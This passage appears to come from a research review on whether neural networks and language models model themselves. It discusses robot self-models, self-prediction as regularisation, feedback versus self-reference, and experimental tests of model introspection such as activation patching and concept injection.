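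In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), the experimenters replaced a walking robot's right hind leg with a damaged one. At first, the robot kept using the model of its old body. A separate network estimated the robot's actual movements from camera images, and the self-model learned from those estimates until its predictions matched them again. In the meantime, the robot's self-model was wrong, which Maes's definition would not allow.

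A robot can also recover without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) separates self-modelling from control adaptation, in which the robot looks for commands that work without first modelling its configuration. Self-modelling takes a lot of data but can cope with very large changes to the body. Either method might get a robot walking again, so the recovery alone wouldn't reveal which one it had used, but a new task might. A robot with an updated model of its body could plan a movement it had never tried, whereas one that had only found a new way to walk would probably have to search again.

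### Networks trained to predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tried something similar with a network's internal states. They trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict the activations of one or more of their own layers. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

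L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) ‖â − a‖²

L_c measures classification errors, a is the list of n actual activations, and â is the network's prediction of them. The coefficient w_s sets how much self-prediction counts. Both â and a depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the latter to make networks simpler.

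They trained each version ten times, on three tasks:

| Task | Network | Weight on self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an extra layer of 2,000 units | 0.5, 1 or 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Word vectors and a hidden layer of 128 units | 100 or 500 |

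They measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a narrow spread means more weights are near zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold, roughly the number of parameters that matter to the trained network. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that predicted activations, so that each network had the same structure as the network it was compared with.

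On all three tasks, networks trained to predict themselves were simpler by both measures, and putting more weight on self-prediction generally lowered the threshold further. Accuracy hardly changed on the images and rose slightly on the film reviews. The exceptions were digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden units and a self-prediction weight of 20 or 50, which failed to learn the digits properly and had unreliable threshold estimates. The threshold estimates also depend on settings that Premakumar and colleagues chose partly by looking at curves, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

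### Is it only regularisation?

Regularisation is any addition to training that pushes a network towards simpler solutions. The extra loss might do this without giving the network a self-model. In the digit networks, the final layer receives the very activations it has to predict, so its prediction is â = Wa + b and the loss depends on

‖(W − I)a + b‖²

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The network can reduce this to zero by setting W = I and b = 0, which just copies the activations to the output. Or it can set W and b to zero, so that it always predicts zero. The loss is then ‖a‖², a familiar penalty on large activations, and the network can reduce it by shrinking them. A network that always predicts zero has no information about its current state.

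Premakumar and colleagues could fairly reply that real training needn't end at either extreme, and that the pressure on W depends on how the activations vary together. This would make self-prediction a different regulariser from a plain penalty on size, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about itself.

It is also hard to work out in advance what a plain penalty would do. With smaller activations, the final layer needs larger weights to classify with the same confidence, which would widen their spread. But smaller activations also make those weights grow more slowly during training, which would narrow it. Someone would have to train otherwise identical networks with

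- no extra loss
- a penalty on activation size, adjusted so that the activations end up as small as in the self-predicting networks
- the task of predicting the network's activations for a different, randomly chosen input
- ordinary self-prediction

If the target were a random input, the best prediction would be roughly the average activation. The network would still be under pressure to make its activations more uniform, but predicting its present state wouldn't help. If the penalty or the random target simplified networks as much as self-prediction did, regularisation would be enough to explain the result. Premakumar and colleagues compared self-prediction only with training without an extra loss. They also don't report how accurate the self-predictions were, so it isn't clear that they were better than an average.

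Even if the predictions had been accurate, the trained network would at most have reported its activations, without using the reports to regulate anything. The final layer produces the class and the predicted activations side by side, and neither affects the other, so removing the predictions after training leaves every classification unchanged.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained image classifiers with or without the extra task of predicting their own attention. One network, the receiver, then had to learn to tell another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

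| Network that produced the patterns | Receiver trained to predict its own attention | Receiver without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict its own attention | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Without this training | 54.58% | 52.78% |

The networks that predicted their own attention were no better at learning a new image task, so Farrell and colleagues argue that extra complexity doesn't explain the advantage. But unlike the ordinary networks, these networks also had layers that switched off some of their attention scores, and the receivers got the altered scores. The large difference between the two rows could therefore come from the switching-off rather than from self-prediction. Farrell and colleagues also didn't test a penalty on activation size, so the question about regularisation remains open.

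Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, used controls that come much closer to meeting the three conditions. The experiments used a small artificial system with 24 components, whose roles the experimenter knew but the learner didn't. The system disabled or replaced its own components, recorded what happened, and trained a model to predict the effects of changes it hadn't tried. As the number of component pairs it had tested rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

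To check that the self-model had learned about this particular system, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each result belonged to the wrong intervention. The self-model's error was 0.0740 with shuffled records and 0.0138 with correct ones. To test the use of the self-model, Tomaszewski compared two versions of the system that both had it. One version ignored it and reconfigured itself at random. Its regret, a measure of how far its choices fell short of the best available, was 0.3826, compared with 0.2614 for the version that used the self-model.

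The learned model did not perform significantly better than a simpler method that stored the effect of disabling each component and added the effects together. It was most useful for redundant pairs, where losing either component does little harm but losing both is serious. The simpler method's stored effects can also count as a self-model under the three conditions, provided that the system repeats its experiments when its components change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can acquire and use information about itself, but weaker evidence that it needs a sophisticated model to do so.

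### How self-reference and self-models come apart

A self-model can represent a single property, such as the delay between a tap and the resulting touch. It doesn't have to represent the whole system or the model itself. The cricket's neuron, for example, signals a chirp without signalling whose chirp it is. A self-model therefore doesn't require self-reference. The reverse is also true, since a quine refers to itself without having a self-model.

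Robot body models are close to the border. A simulation of the whole robot plainly stands for the robot as far as its engineers are concerned, but the robot could plan with it just as well if nothing inside marked the simulated body as its own. The clearer cases are these:

| | With a self-model | Without a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| With self-reference | A 3-Lisp program that inspects its own state in the middle of a calculation and changes what it does next | A quine, which prints its own source code but has no information about how it is running |
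| Without self-reference | A forward model that predicts how a touch from one's own hand will feel | A thermostat that compares the room's temperature with a setting |

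## Whether feedback alone is self-reference or self-modelling

A thermostat works by feedback, since the heater it controls warms the room it measures. A network that reads its own words may still seem different, because it processes something it wrote. The argument that this amounts to self-reference has three premises:

1. A network's output belongs to the network.
2. Output feedback makes the network process that output.
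3. To process something that is in fact one's own is to refer to oneself.

The first premise is true enough if "belongs" just means that the network, together with the sampler's random draw, produced the output. The second is true with a few exceptions. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third, which conflates processing a thing with referring to it. Someone who finds their old shopping list and reads "milk" thinks about milk, not about the list or its author. Likewise, when a language model reads back the "112" it wrote for 17 × 6, the token stands for a number, if it stands for anything.

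### Newton's method and a howling loudspeaker

Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 turns each estimate x into a better one, ½(x + 2/x). Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each output becomes the next input, so the first two premises hold, but no part of the calculation stands for the calculation itself. When a microphone faces its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder on each pass until it howls. The equipment continuously processes its own output, but nothing in it denotes anything.

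A defender could restrict the third premise to systems that already represent things, as language models plausibly do. But Perry represented many things while he followed his own trail of sugar round the supermarket. He referred to himself, in a way, when he thought of "the shopper with the torn sack", but only because the description happened to fit him. If he had thought only about the sugar, he would not have referred to himself, even though it came from his own sack.

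Newton's method comes closer to self-modelling. Its update can be written as x − f(x)/f′(x), where f(x) = x² − 2 measures how far the current estimate x is from solving the equation. At x = 1.5, f(x) is 0.25. This value seems to meet all three conditions for a self-model, since it carries information about an error, changes with the error and helps to correct it, but it would be the same if 1.5 had come from somewhere other than the method.

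Newton's estimates of a square root are always slightly too high after the first step. A program that recorded this tendency and lowered its estimates to compensate would be using information about itself.

### The same tokens, whoever wrote them

As with the prefilled "112", identical tokens put a standard decoder (the kind of transformer that generates text one token at a time) in the same state whoever wrote them. That state doesn't record authorship as such, so a language model of this kind can't do better by registering that the words are its own.

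The text can still be evidence of who wrote it, because writers differ in the words they choose. The network also has a more unusual kind of evidence: at each position it has already computed how likely it was to produce each word, so later activations can record how well the actual word fitted those predictions.

Suppose a model has written "The soup was" and gives "hot" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1. Another writer would choose either word half the time. If the two writers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model wrote the next word:

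| Next word | Model's probability | Other writer's probability | Chance that the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |

One time in ten, the sampler draws "cold". Judging from the text alone, the odds are then 5 to 1 against the model having written the word, even though it did. A model that judged authorship by how well a word fit its own predictions would attribute its own "cold" to the other writer and the other writer's "hot" to itself.

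Longer passages make it easier to tell the model from the other writer. In twenty such choices, the model would on average produce eighteen "hot"s and two "cold"s, and it is about 1,600 times as likely as the other writer to produce that run. But this calculation requires knowing the other writer's habits, and no passage, however long, could distinguish the model from a writer with the same habits.

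A common measure of fit is surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. Here it is 0.11 for "hot" and 2.30 for "cold". *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that when a model samples text itself, the average surprise equals the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out they are. In this example the entropy is 0.33, while the other writer's average surprise is 1.20. Someone who always wrote "hot" would average only 0.11, so low surprise doesn't show that the model wrote the text either.

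Models register surprise, meaning how poorly a word fits their prediction, and this affects what they do next. Asvin G. and Lindsey found activations that track surprise, and when they steered a model's activations towards higher surprise, its next predictions became more spread out.

### When the tokens or the numbers change

The same-text argument assumes that the network receives identical tokens, which isn't always true of text that looks identical on screen. Many chat models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the software removes it from later turns. When the model rereads its answer without that reasoning, its activations differ from those it had while writing, and an answer it had found almost certain may now seem improbable. Removing the reasoning therefore tends to make authorship harder to detect. The model would receive the same tokens in the next turn if a stranger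 had supplied the same visible conversation.

The tokens can also change. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training AI agents, notes that converting tokens to text and back may not recover the originals, because different token sequences can spell the same text. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), servers often rebuild a model's earlier turns in this way. Ordinary text usually comes back unchanged, but a control marker that has leaked into the text comes back as ordinary characters. In principle, an unusual division into tokens could reveal that the model wrote the text, since pasted text is normally divided in the standard way.

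Rounding can also change the probabilities a model gives the same tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) notes that this can happen when two programs run the same model, because they do the arithmetic differently. Even with one program, results can vary with how many requests a server is handling at once, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in a post about work by the company Thinking Machines. Neither kind of variation records who wrote the text.

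The most important difference is one that chat software adds deliberately, the marker for whose turn it is. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The blind spot was

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Tsui found that 14 open models that don't reason before answering corrected errors less often in their own turn than in the user's, with an average gap of 64.5%. The models hadn't written the errors in either case, so authorship can't explain the gap. Tsui also averaged the difference in activations between the two conditions, and steering two smaller models along this direction made them correct errors in their own turn. Because the position of the error changed along with the role label, Tsui claims to have found a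 representation of conversational role, not authorship. A model could use this representation to attribute text to itself, but the attribution would be wrong whenever someone else had written the text in the model's turn.

### Content that depends on history

Identical activations can differ in content. Photographs of identical twins may match exactly, yet each shows the twin who stood in front of the camera. Likewise, the activations after "112" might refer to the model's own output if the model wrote "112", and to a developer's text if a developer wrote it.

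Theories of representation give this reply some support. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks how a language model's internal states could be about anything, describes two ingredients of most such theories. The first is information that a system uses, as when someone uses smoke to find a fire. The second is a history of selection or learning that gives a state its function, without which there would be no standard by which the state could be wrong. For example, neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because evolution selected them for detecting edges, and they misrepresent when they fire with no edge present.

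However, these theories mostly appeal to the history of the mechanism. A language model's weights come from the same training whether the model or a developer wrote "112", so the resulting activations presumably have the same function too. Even if the origin of this particular token changed the content, as with the photographs, the difference could never affect what the network does next, so the network couldn't use it to predict, regulate or report anything. The difference also wouldn't amount to self-attribution, just as a photograph of you doesn't represent you as the photographer.

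### A slot for the last estimate

The history reply is more convincing when a network has been trained with a special input for its own output. The clearest case is diffusion self-conditioning, which gives the network a separate input for its previous estimate. In *Analog Bits*, Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022) contrast this input with the usual extra inputs, such as a class label or a small image from another network, which come from outside the network.

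In about half of the training examples, the slot contains only zeros. In the rest, the network makes one estimate with zeros in the slot, then makes a second with the first estimate in the slot. Training adjusts the weights only through the second estimate. Self-conditioning improved the images in all three settings where Chen and colleagues compared networks with and without it.

The slot has held only zeros and the network's own estimates, and training shaped the weights to use them. So the slot may have the function of representing the network's last estimate, by the same reasoning that applies to edge detectors. It could also misrepresent, if someone put something else there. Newton's method and the microphone have no such history. This reasoning seems to be the best argument that feedback can amount to self-reference.

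But training is compatible with the slot representing either "a guess at the clean image" or "my last guess at the clean image". Training rewards accuracy about the image, so the source of the guess matters only if the network learns something particular about its own guesses. Suppose its guesses were usually too dark and it learned to brighten them. It would then brighten another program's guess too, even if that guess was already bright enough, and this mistake would be a good reason to say that the slot represented the network's own guess.

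AlphaFold allows a rough test because its recycling step has a similar input for its previous draft. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) used this input for structures made by Rosetta, a program based on physical energies. They had five small designed proteins whose structures when bound to their targets were known from experiments.

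| What AlphaFold received besides the sequences | Complexes it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No structure | 3 of 5 |
| The target's structure, as a template | 1 of 5 |
| The same template, plus Rosetta's draft in the slot | 5 of 5 |

Three of AlphaFold's five predictions were closer to the experimental structure than Rosetta's designs were, so AlphaFold didn't simply copy the drafts. *ProteinDJ*, a later protein-design software package, uses the same method.

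We can explain why Rosetta's drafts helped AlphaFold by saying that it represented each one as "a draft of this protein's structure", with no reference to AlphaFold itself. A defender could say that AlphaFold misrepresented the drafts as its own, since things can be used outside their function. But a frog that misrepresents a lead pellet as a fly and swallows it goes hungry, whereas Rosetta's drafts improved AlphaFold's predictions. Bennett and colleagues weren't testing this question and didn't compare Rosetta's drafts with equally accurate ones from AlphaFold. That comparison might have shown that AlphaFold treats its own errors differently.

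### Preserving structure

Zhang and colleagues propose a different way to distinguish self-reference from iteration. In iteration, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), f can be any function, but they hold that self-reference requires f to be one-to-one and to preserve, at least roughly, the relations between the parts of x. One of their examples is a camera pointed at the screen that shows its picture, which produces screens within screens.

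This criterion correctly excludes Newton's method, which isn't one-to-one, since 1 and 2 both lead to 1.5. But it includes the hour hand of a clock. Moving every position forward by one hour is one-to-one and preserves distances, yet the hand doesn't refer to itself. The microphone may also meet the criterion if the equipment returns a faithful, louder copy of each sound. The criterion also seems to exclude clear cases of self-reference, such as a program that prints the length of its own code, because many different programs have the same length.

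The camera example is persuasive because the picture on the screen resembles the screen. That resemblance is between a representation and what it represents, but the criterion compares each state with the next. If someone repeatedly photocopies a city map, each time from the latest copy, every copy preserves the structure of the one before, but the last is still a map of the city, not of the photocopier. A self-model that worked by resemblance would need a state whose structure matched the network's.

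### Mistaking a choice for evidence

A system can also go wrong because it processes its own output as it would anyone else's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert to predict what happens, and in those records the opened box always contains the prize.

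Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because that is what an opened box meant in the records. The true chance is one half. In symbols,

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

where a is the choice of box. The first expression treats the choice as something observed. The second treats it as an intervention, which has effects but is no evidence about what came before it. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion.

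Their second example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned from this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. These probabilities imply the following:

| Probability that machine 3 is the best | Choice treated as evidence | Choice treated as an intervention |
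|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing it | 60% | 20% |
| After it fails to pay | 33% | 8% |

In the middle column, the model ends up more confident in the machine than it was at the start, although its only information from the world is that the machine didn't pay. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds with the model treating its own choices as evidence, and three with it treating them as interventions. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the evidence runs, but mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three intervention runs.

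The solution is a limited kind of self-attribution. The model has to process "I chose machine 3" differently from "the expert chose machine 3", and Ortega and colleagues suggest treating the two as different symbols. They compare this to the copy of a motor command that helps the brain tell its own actions from outside events. By the same-text argument, a language model can make this distinction only if something in its input marks it, such as the turn labels. The model also has to learn what the mark implies. In Ortega and colleagues' training method, the model acts, and the expert then reveals what the right action would have been. Recordings of the expert aren't enough in general, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's choice.

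The delusion depends on a hidden factor, which here is the expert's knowledge of where the prize is. If the model can also see the prize, or if later observations soon reveal where it is, the two treatments lead to much the same answer. So the problem may not be serious in every conversation.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later found something similar in language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they gave models a list of words, each with a number, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that had a chosen error rate, and scored each new addition separately so that a wrong total carried over from earlier didn't count as a new error. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. One possible explanation is that the hidden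 factor is the writer's reliability, since in ordinary text a page of wrong sums is evidence that the next sum will also be wrong.

The errors were planted, so this effect doesn't depend on authorship either. It disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, which Sinha and colleagues suggest may be due to their training or to the removal of earlier reasoning. These models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. (Sinha and colleagues call the effect "self-conditioning", but it has nothing to do with the diffusion method.)

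### Two copies in conversation

Suppose two copies of one model talk to each other, and each receives the other's messages as user messages. Whether a copy is reading its own output depends on what counts as the system, although the activations are the same either way. If the system is the set of weights, it produces both sides of the conversation, and the feedback argument implies that each copy refers to itself by reading the other. If the system is one running copy, reading the other's messages is not self-reference.

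The calculations would also be the same if a single copy wrote one side, swapped the turn labels and then wrote the other. So the network cannot detect how many copies there are, any more than it can detect who wrote a text.

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* describes a real example of this, in which one instance of AlphaFold predicts a structure and passes it to a second instance as a template. The second instance's confidence predicts the structure's accuracy well. AlphaFold can also assess candidate structures from other sources, so nothing suggests that the second instance represents the first as itself.

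When two copies of a model converse, how well a message fits a copy's predictions would be a poor guide to which copy wrote it, because each would probably predict the other's messages fairly well. The turn labels would be more useful. Suppose a copy used them to keep its own promises, such as a promise to send an email, and not the other's. It would be attributing outputs to itself in a way that affected its behaviour. Feedback alone wouldn't give it that ability, since both copies' messages return as input.

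### A human text identical to the model's own

Suppose a person's reply to a customer happens to match, token for token, what the model would have written, and a developer puts that reply in the model's turn. If some activation normally represented "I wrote this", it would wrongly do so here too, and nothing in the network could reveal the mistake.

Such coincidences are rare for long texts, but text that merely fits a model's predictions is common. A famous speech the model has memorised, for example, fits them very well. Asvin G. and Lindsey also cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models used as judges prefer text with low surprise, whoever wrote it. A signal based on fit is therefore an unreliable record of authorship.

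It may still be quite reliable about whether a text is what the model would have written, which is true of the person's reply to the customer. A signal that carried this information, changed when the model's predictions changed and helped regulate what the model did next could meet the conditions for a self-model, even if it didn't identify the author. It wouldn't depend on output feedback, because a network can compare a stranger's words with its predictions as well as it can its own words.

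## What evidence would separate reading an output from modelling oneself

A network that changes "112" to "102" may have redone the multiplication, or it may have used some trace of how close it came to writing "102" the first time. To find out which, an experimenter has to work out what causes what among three things: the network's internal state just before it answered (S), the output (O), and the later report or revision (R). The state can influence the report by two paths:

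- S → O → R, through the output
- S → R, around the output

If a network only reads its output, its earlier internal state can affect the revision only through that output, so changing the state while holding the output fixed makes no difference to the revision. A network that uses a self-model of its earlier state needs a second path from that state to the revision that bypasses the output. In a transformer, this path runs through the keys and values cached at earlier positions.

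Comparing the network with an outsider who has the same evidence is a better test for a self-model of lasting habits. A network that had learned that its answers to multiplication problems are usually too high could apply this to its output without any trace of its earlier state.

### Changing the state without changing the text

In ordinary use, a model's internal state and its output change together, because the state sets the probabilities the output is sampled from. Changing the prompt can't separate them in a standard decoder, because the same tokens always produce the same state. The experimenter has to patch the activations and set the output separately by prefilling it.

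Suppose someone does this with 17 × 6, asks the network to check its answer, and records how often it changes the answer. (These numbers are invented.)

| State before the answer | "112" on the page | "102" on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards 112 | 50% | 20% |
| Leaning towards 102 | 70% | 5% |

When the output is "112", changing the state raises the rate from 50% to 70%. The output stayed the same, so it can't explain the increase. If the network only read its output, the two rows would be identical. When the state leans towards 112, changing the output lowers the rate from 50% to 20%, so the network also reads its output.

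Changing both the output and the state lowers the rate from 50% to 5%, but there is no single right way to divide that 45-point drop between them, because the split depends on which changes first. If the output changes first, it accounts for 30 points of the drop and the state for 15. If the state changes first, the rate rises by 20 points, then falls by 65 when the output changes. It is safer to report all four numbers.

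The state also has opposite effects in the two columns. A state that favours 102 makes the network more likely to replace "112" and less likely to replace "102". If patching had merely disturbed the network, it would probably have shifted both columns in the same direction.

Even this result wouldn't establish a self-model. The state favouring 102 might contain partial results, such as 10 × 6 = 60, that later steps reuse. These are facts about multiplication, and the network could use them without representing them as its own. A better test would be to ask the network how close it came to giving a different answer, because the arithmetic alone doesn't determine that.

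### When the input explains the match

A model's report can also match an internal state that didn't cause it, because both depend on the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) identifies this problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. A language model was given short descriptions of people's actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and had to predict the labels for new descriptions. It did much better than chance, which seemed to show that it had access to its own activations.

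However, one set of labels came from a probe for ethical violations, so the model could do well just by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The activations still determined the probe's labels, but those labels no longer matched anything in the text, and the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. Another set of labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most. On these, a simple classifier that saw only the word vectors entering the first layer did at least as well as the model.

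Patching avoids this problem, since the input stays the same while the state changes.

### Lindsey's four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for when a model's description of its internal state demonstrates introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something it doesn't know |
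| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model correctly calls itself a transformer because training taught it to |
| Internality | The state's influence on the description doesn't pass through the model's earlier outputs | A model works out that someone has jailbroken it (got round its safety training) by reading its own odd replies |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as a state of its own before or while reporting it | Someone stimulates neurons that make a model say "love"; it begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" |

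Grounding is close to the tracking condition for a self-model, and internality rules out descriptions that the model gets by reading its own output. The "love" case meets the first three criteria because the description is true, depends on the state and doesn't come from rereading anything. But the model doesn't recognize its state until it has produced the word.

Lindsey says the experiments don't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation. They test for it indirectly, with a question that the model can't answer from the internal state alone. An impulse to say "love" would help the model answer "What are you thinking about?" but not "Do you notice an unexpected thought?" To answer "yes" to the second question, the model seems to need a further step that registers the impulse as out of place.

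Singh and colleagues reply that the further step could be very crude. For example, a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large could reliably detect interventions without monitoring the state itself. They want evidence of a representation that is about another representation, which they compare to reflection in programming languages.

This is a stricter standard than the three conditions for a self-model. The crude rule's measurement meets all three, in the same thin sense as the memory-overflow signal in Maes's family-tree program. Evidence of a path around the output could therefore show that a network has a self-model without settling whether it introspects in Singh and colleagues' sense.

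### Five tests

| Test | Prediction if the network only reads its output | Prediction if it uses a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the author and keep every token | No change | No change |
| Change the earlier state and keep the text | No change | The report changes to fit the new state |
| Cut the feedback path, so that later steps can't read the output | The report is no better than the question alone allows | The report still fits the earlier state |
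| Ablate the supposed self-representation | Checking one's own work and checking a stranger's suffer equally | Mainly tasks about the network itself suffer |
| Compare the network's self-predictions with an equally informed outsider's | The outsider does as well | The network does better |

By the same-text argument, neither account predicts that swapping the author will change behaviour. The swap is still a useful check on the experiment, because if behaviour does change, something else, such as a turn marker, must have changed too.

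An experimenter can change the network's earlier internal state while keeping the text fixed. If the network's report changes to match the new state, that is direct evidence against the view that it only reads its output. If the report doesn't change, that is weaker evidence against a self-model of that state, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or made too small a change.

The experimenter can cut the feedback path by stopping later positions from attending to the output. The network might still recompute its answer from the question, which remains in the input. Lindsey describes a spectrum between recomputing what one would have said from the raw input and consulting a stored representation of what one was about to say. A report that survives this cut therefore counts against output-reading only if the experimenter has also ruled out recomputation, for example by altering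 the stored representation while leaving the question's tokens unchanged.

The result is also ambiguous if the network fails the test when attention to the output's own position is blocked. Blocking attention there hides the chosen word, but it also hides the activations where the network first compares that word with its prediction. A network that modelled itself by measuring surprise would therefore fail, just as one that only read its output would.

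Testing a self-representation by ablation requires a matched task about someone else. If removing a component reduced a network's ability to find mistakes in its own sums and in a student's by the same amount, the component would probably be for arithmetic. Removing a random component of the same size would show how much damage to expect from ablation in general.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified small groups of attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention step) that influence whether a model reports a change to its activations, in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. If these heads are part of a self-representation, they should matter much less when the model has to spot an odd word in someone else's paragraph. If they matter just as much, that would suggest they detect oddness in general.

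### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires introspection to give information about internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then report a fever correctly, and the report depends on the fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

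Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Song and colleagues varied the request and found that four models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

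Temperature is hard for a network to detect, because the sampler applies it and it never enters the activations. But if the output contains many more improbable words than the network's own predictions would normally produce, the network could infer that the temperature is probably high. The models apparently did not use this evidence.

Binder and colleagues (2024) ran an early and influential test of whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, using GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. They fine-tuned each model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. For the prompt 17 × 6, the correct prediction would be "1" if the model would write "112" and "0" if it would write "102". They also trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted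 its own answers better than the second did, and its predictions stayed accurate after the experimenters deliberately changed its behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in training.

Singh and colleagues note that the model might just have simulated its own response to the hypothetical prompt. It could begin working out the answer and read off the second character, without representing anything about its own workings. Lindsey would call this self-modelling or self-simulation and keep "introspection" for access to current internal states. The simulation seems to meet the conditions for a self-model, because the simulated answer carries information about what the model would do, changes when the model's dispositions change, and is used to predict them.

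A more damaging objection is that the outsider may have been at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Two models with different training data have different habits, and each may find its own easier to learn. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by measuring how similar models were. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. In one experiment, they measured each model's preference between two sentences directly, as

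Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked each model which sentence was better English. If models could consult their own preferences, a model's answers should match its own Δ more closely than they match a near-twin's, by more than the small difference between the twins would explain. Song and colleagues found no extra match of this kind, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. But their models weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't show that Binder and colleagues' trained models lacked this ability.

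The outsider can also be too similar to the network to be useful, because an exact copy would predict the network as well as the network predicts itself, however good the network's self-model is. A tie with a near-twin is therefore weak evidence against a self-model, though an advantage over one would be strong evidence of privileged information.

Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion weights to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and also trained each to predict the other's. It found that the other model predicted a model's answers as well as that model did, so there was no sign of privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than outside models' explanations did, even when the outside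 models were stronger. But the outside models came from different model families, so the similarity objection still applies.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that an outsider trained on a limited set of examples is too weak a comparison, and uses other models' actual behaviour as its baseline instead. Models that share a habit will predict one another well without any self-knowledge. Against this baseline, it found that models' self-descriptions were generic. Binder and colleagues' result is best treated as evidence that a model can learn to predict itself on simple tasks, though the source of its advantage is still disputed.

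### Concept injection

Concept injection is the best-known way of changing a model's state while keeping the text fixed. It is steering with a vector that represents a known concept. Lindsey's main version works as follows:

1. Record the activations at one layer when the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference, v, represents bread.
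3. Start a new conversation and explain that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into the model's activations.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
5. Compare the replies with those from trials without an injection.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the injected concept and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about a fifth of trials at the best settings. The text before the first word of the reply is the same with and without the injection, so a difference in that word can't come from the model reading its own output.

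One main weakness of the injection method is that it creates states that never occur in training. A model might monitor its ordinary states well and still miss an injected vector, or it might notice the vector only because it responds to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues tested the second possibility by adding a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had seemed able to detect injections often reported one here too. Even when they could also choose "the text was manipulated", they failed to reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

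Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is a form of introspection, provided the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it. This seems right for the narrower question of whether a model can detect its internal state without reading its output, because even a general anomaly signal can respond to a changed state while the text stays fixed. But the obsession test shows that such a signal isn't enough to support the claim "I detect an injected thought".

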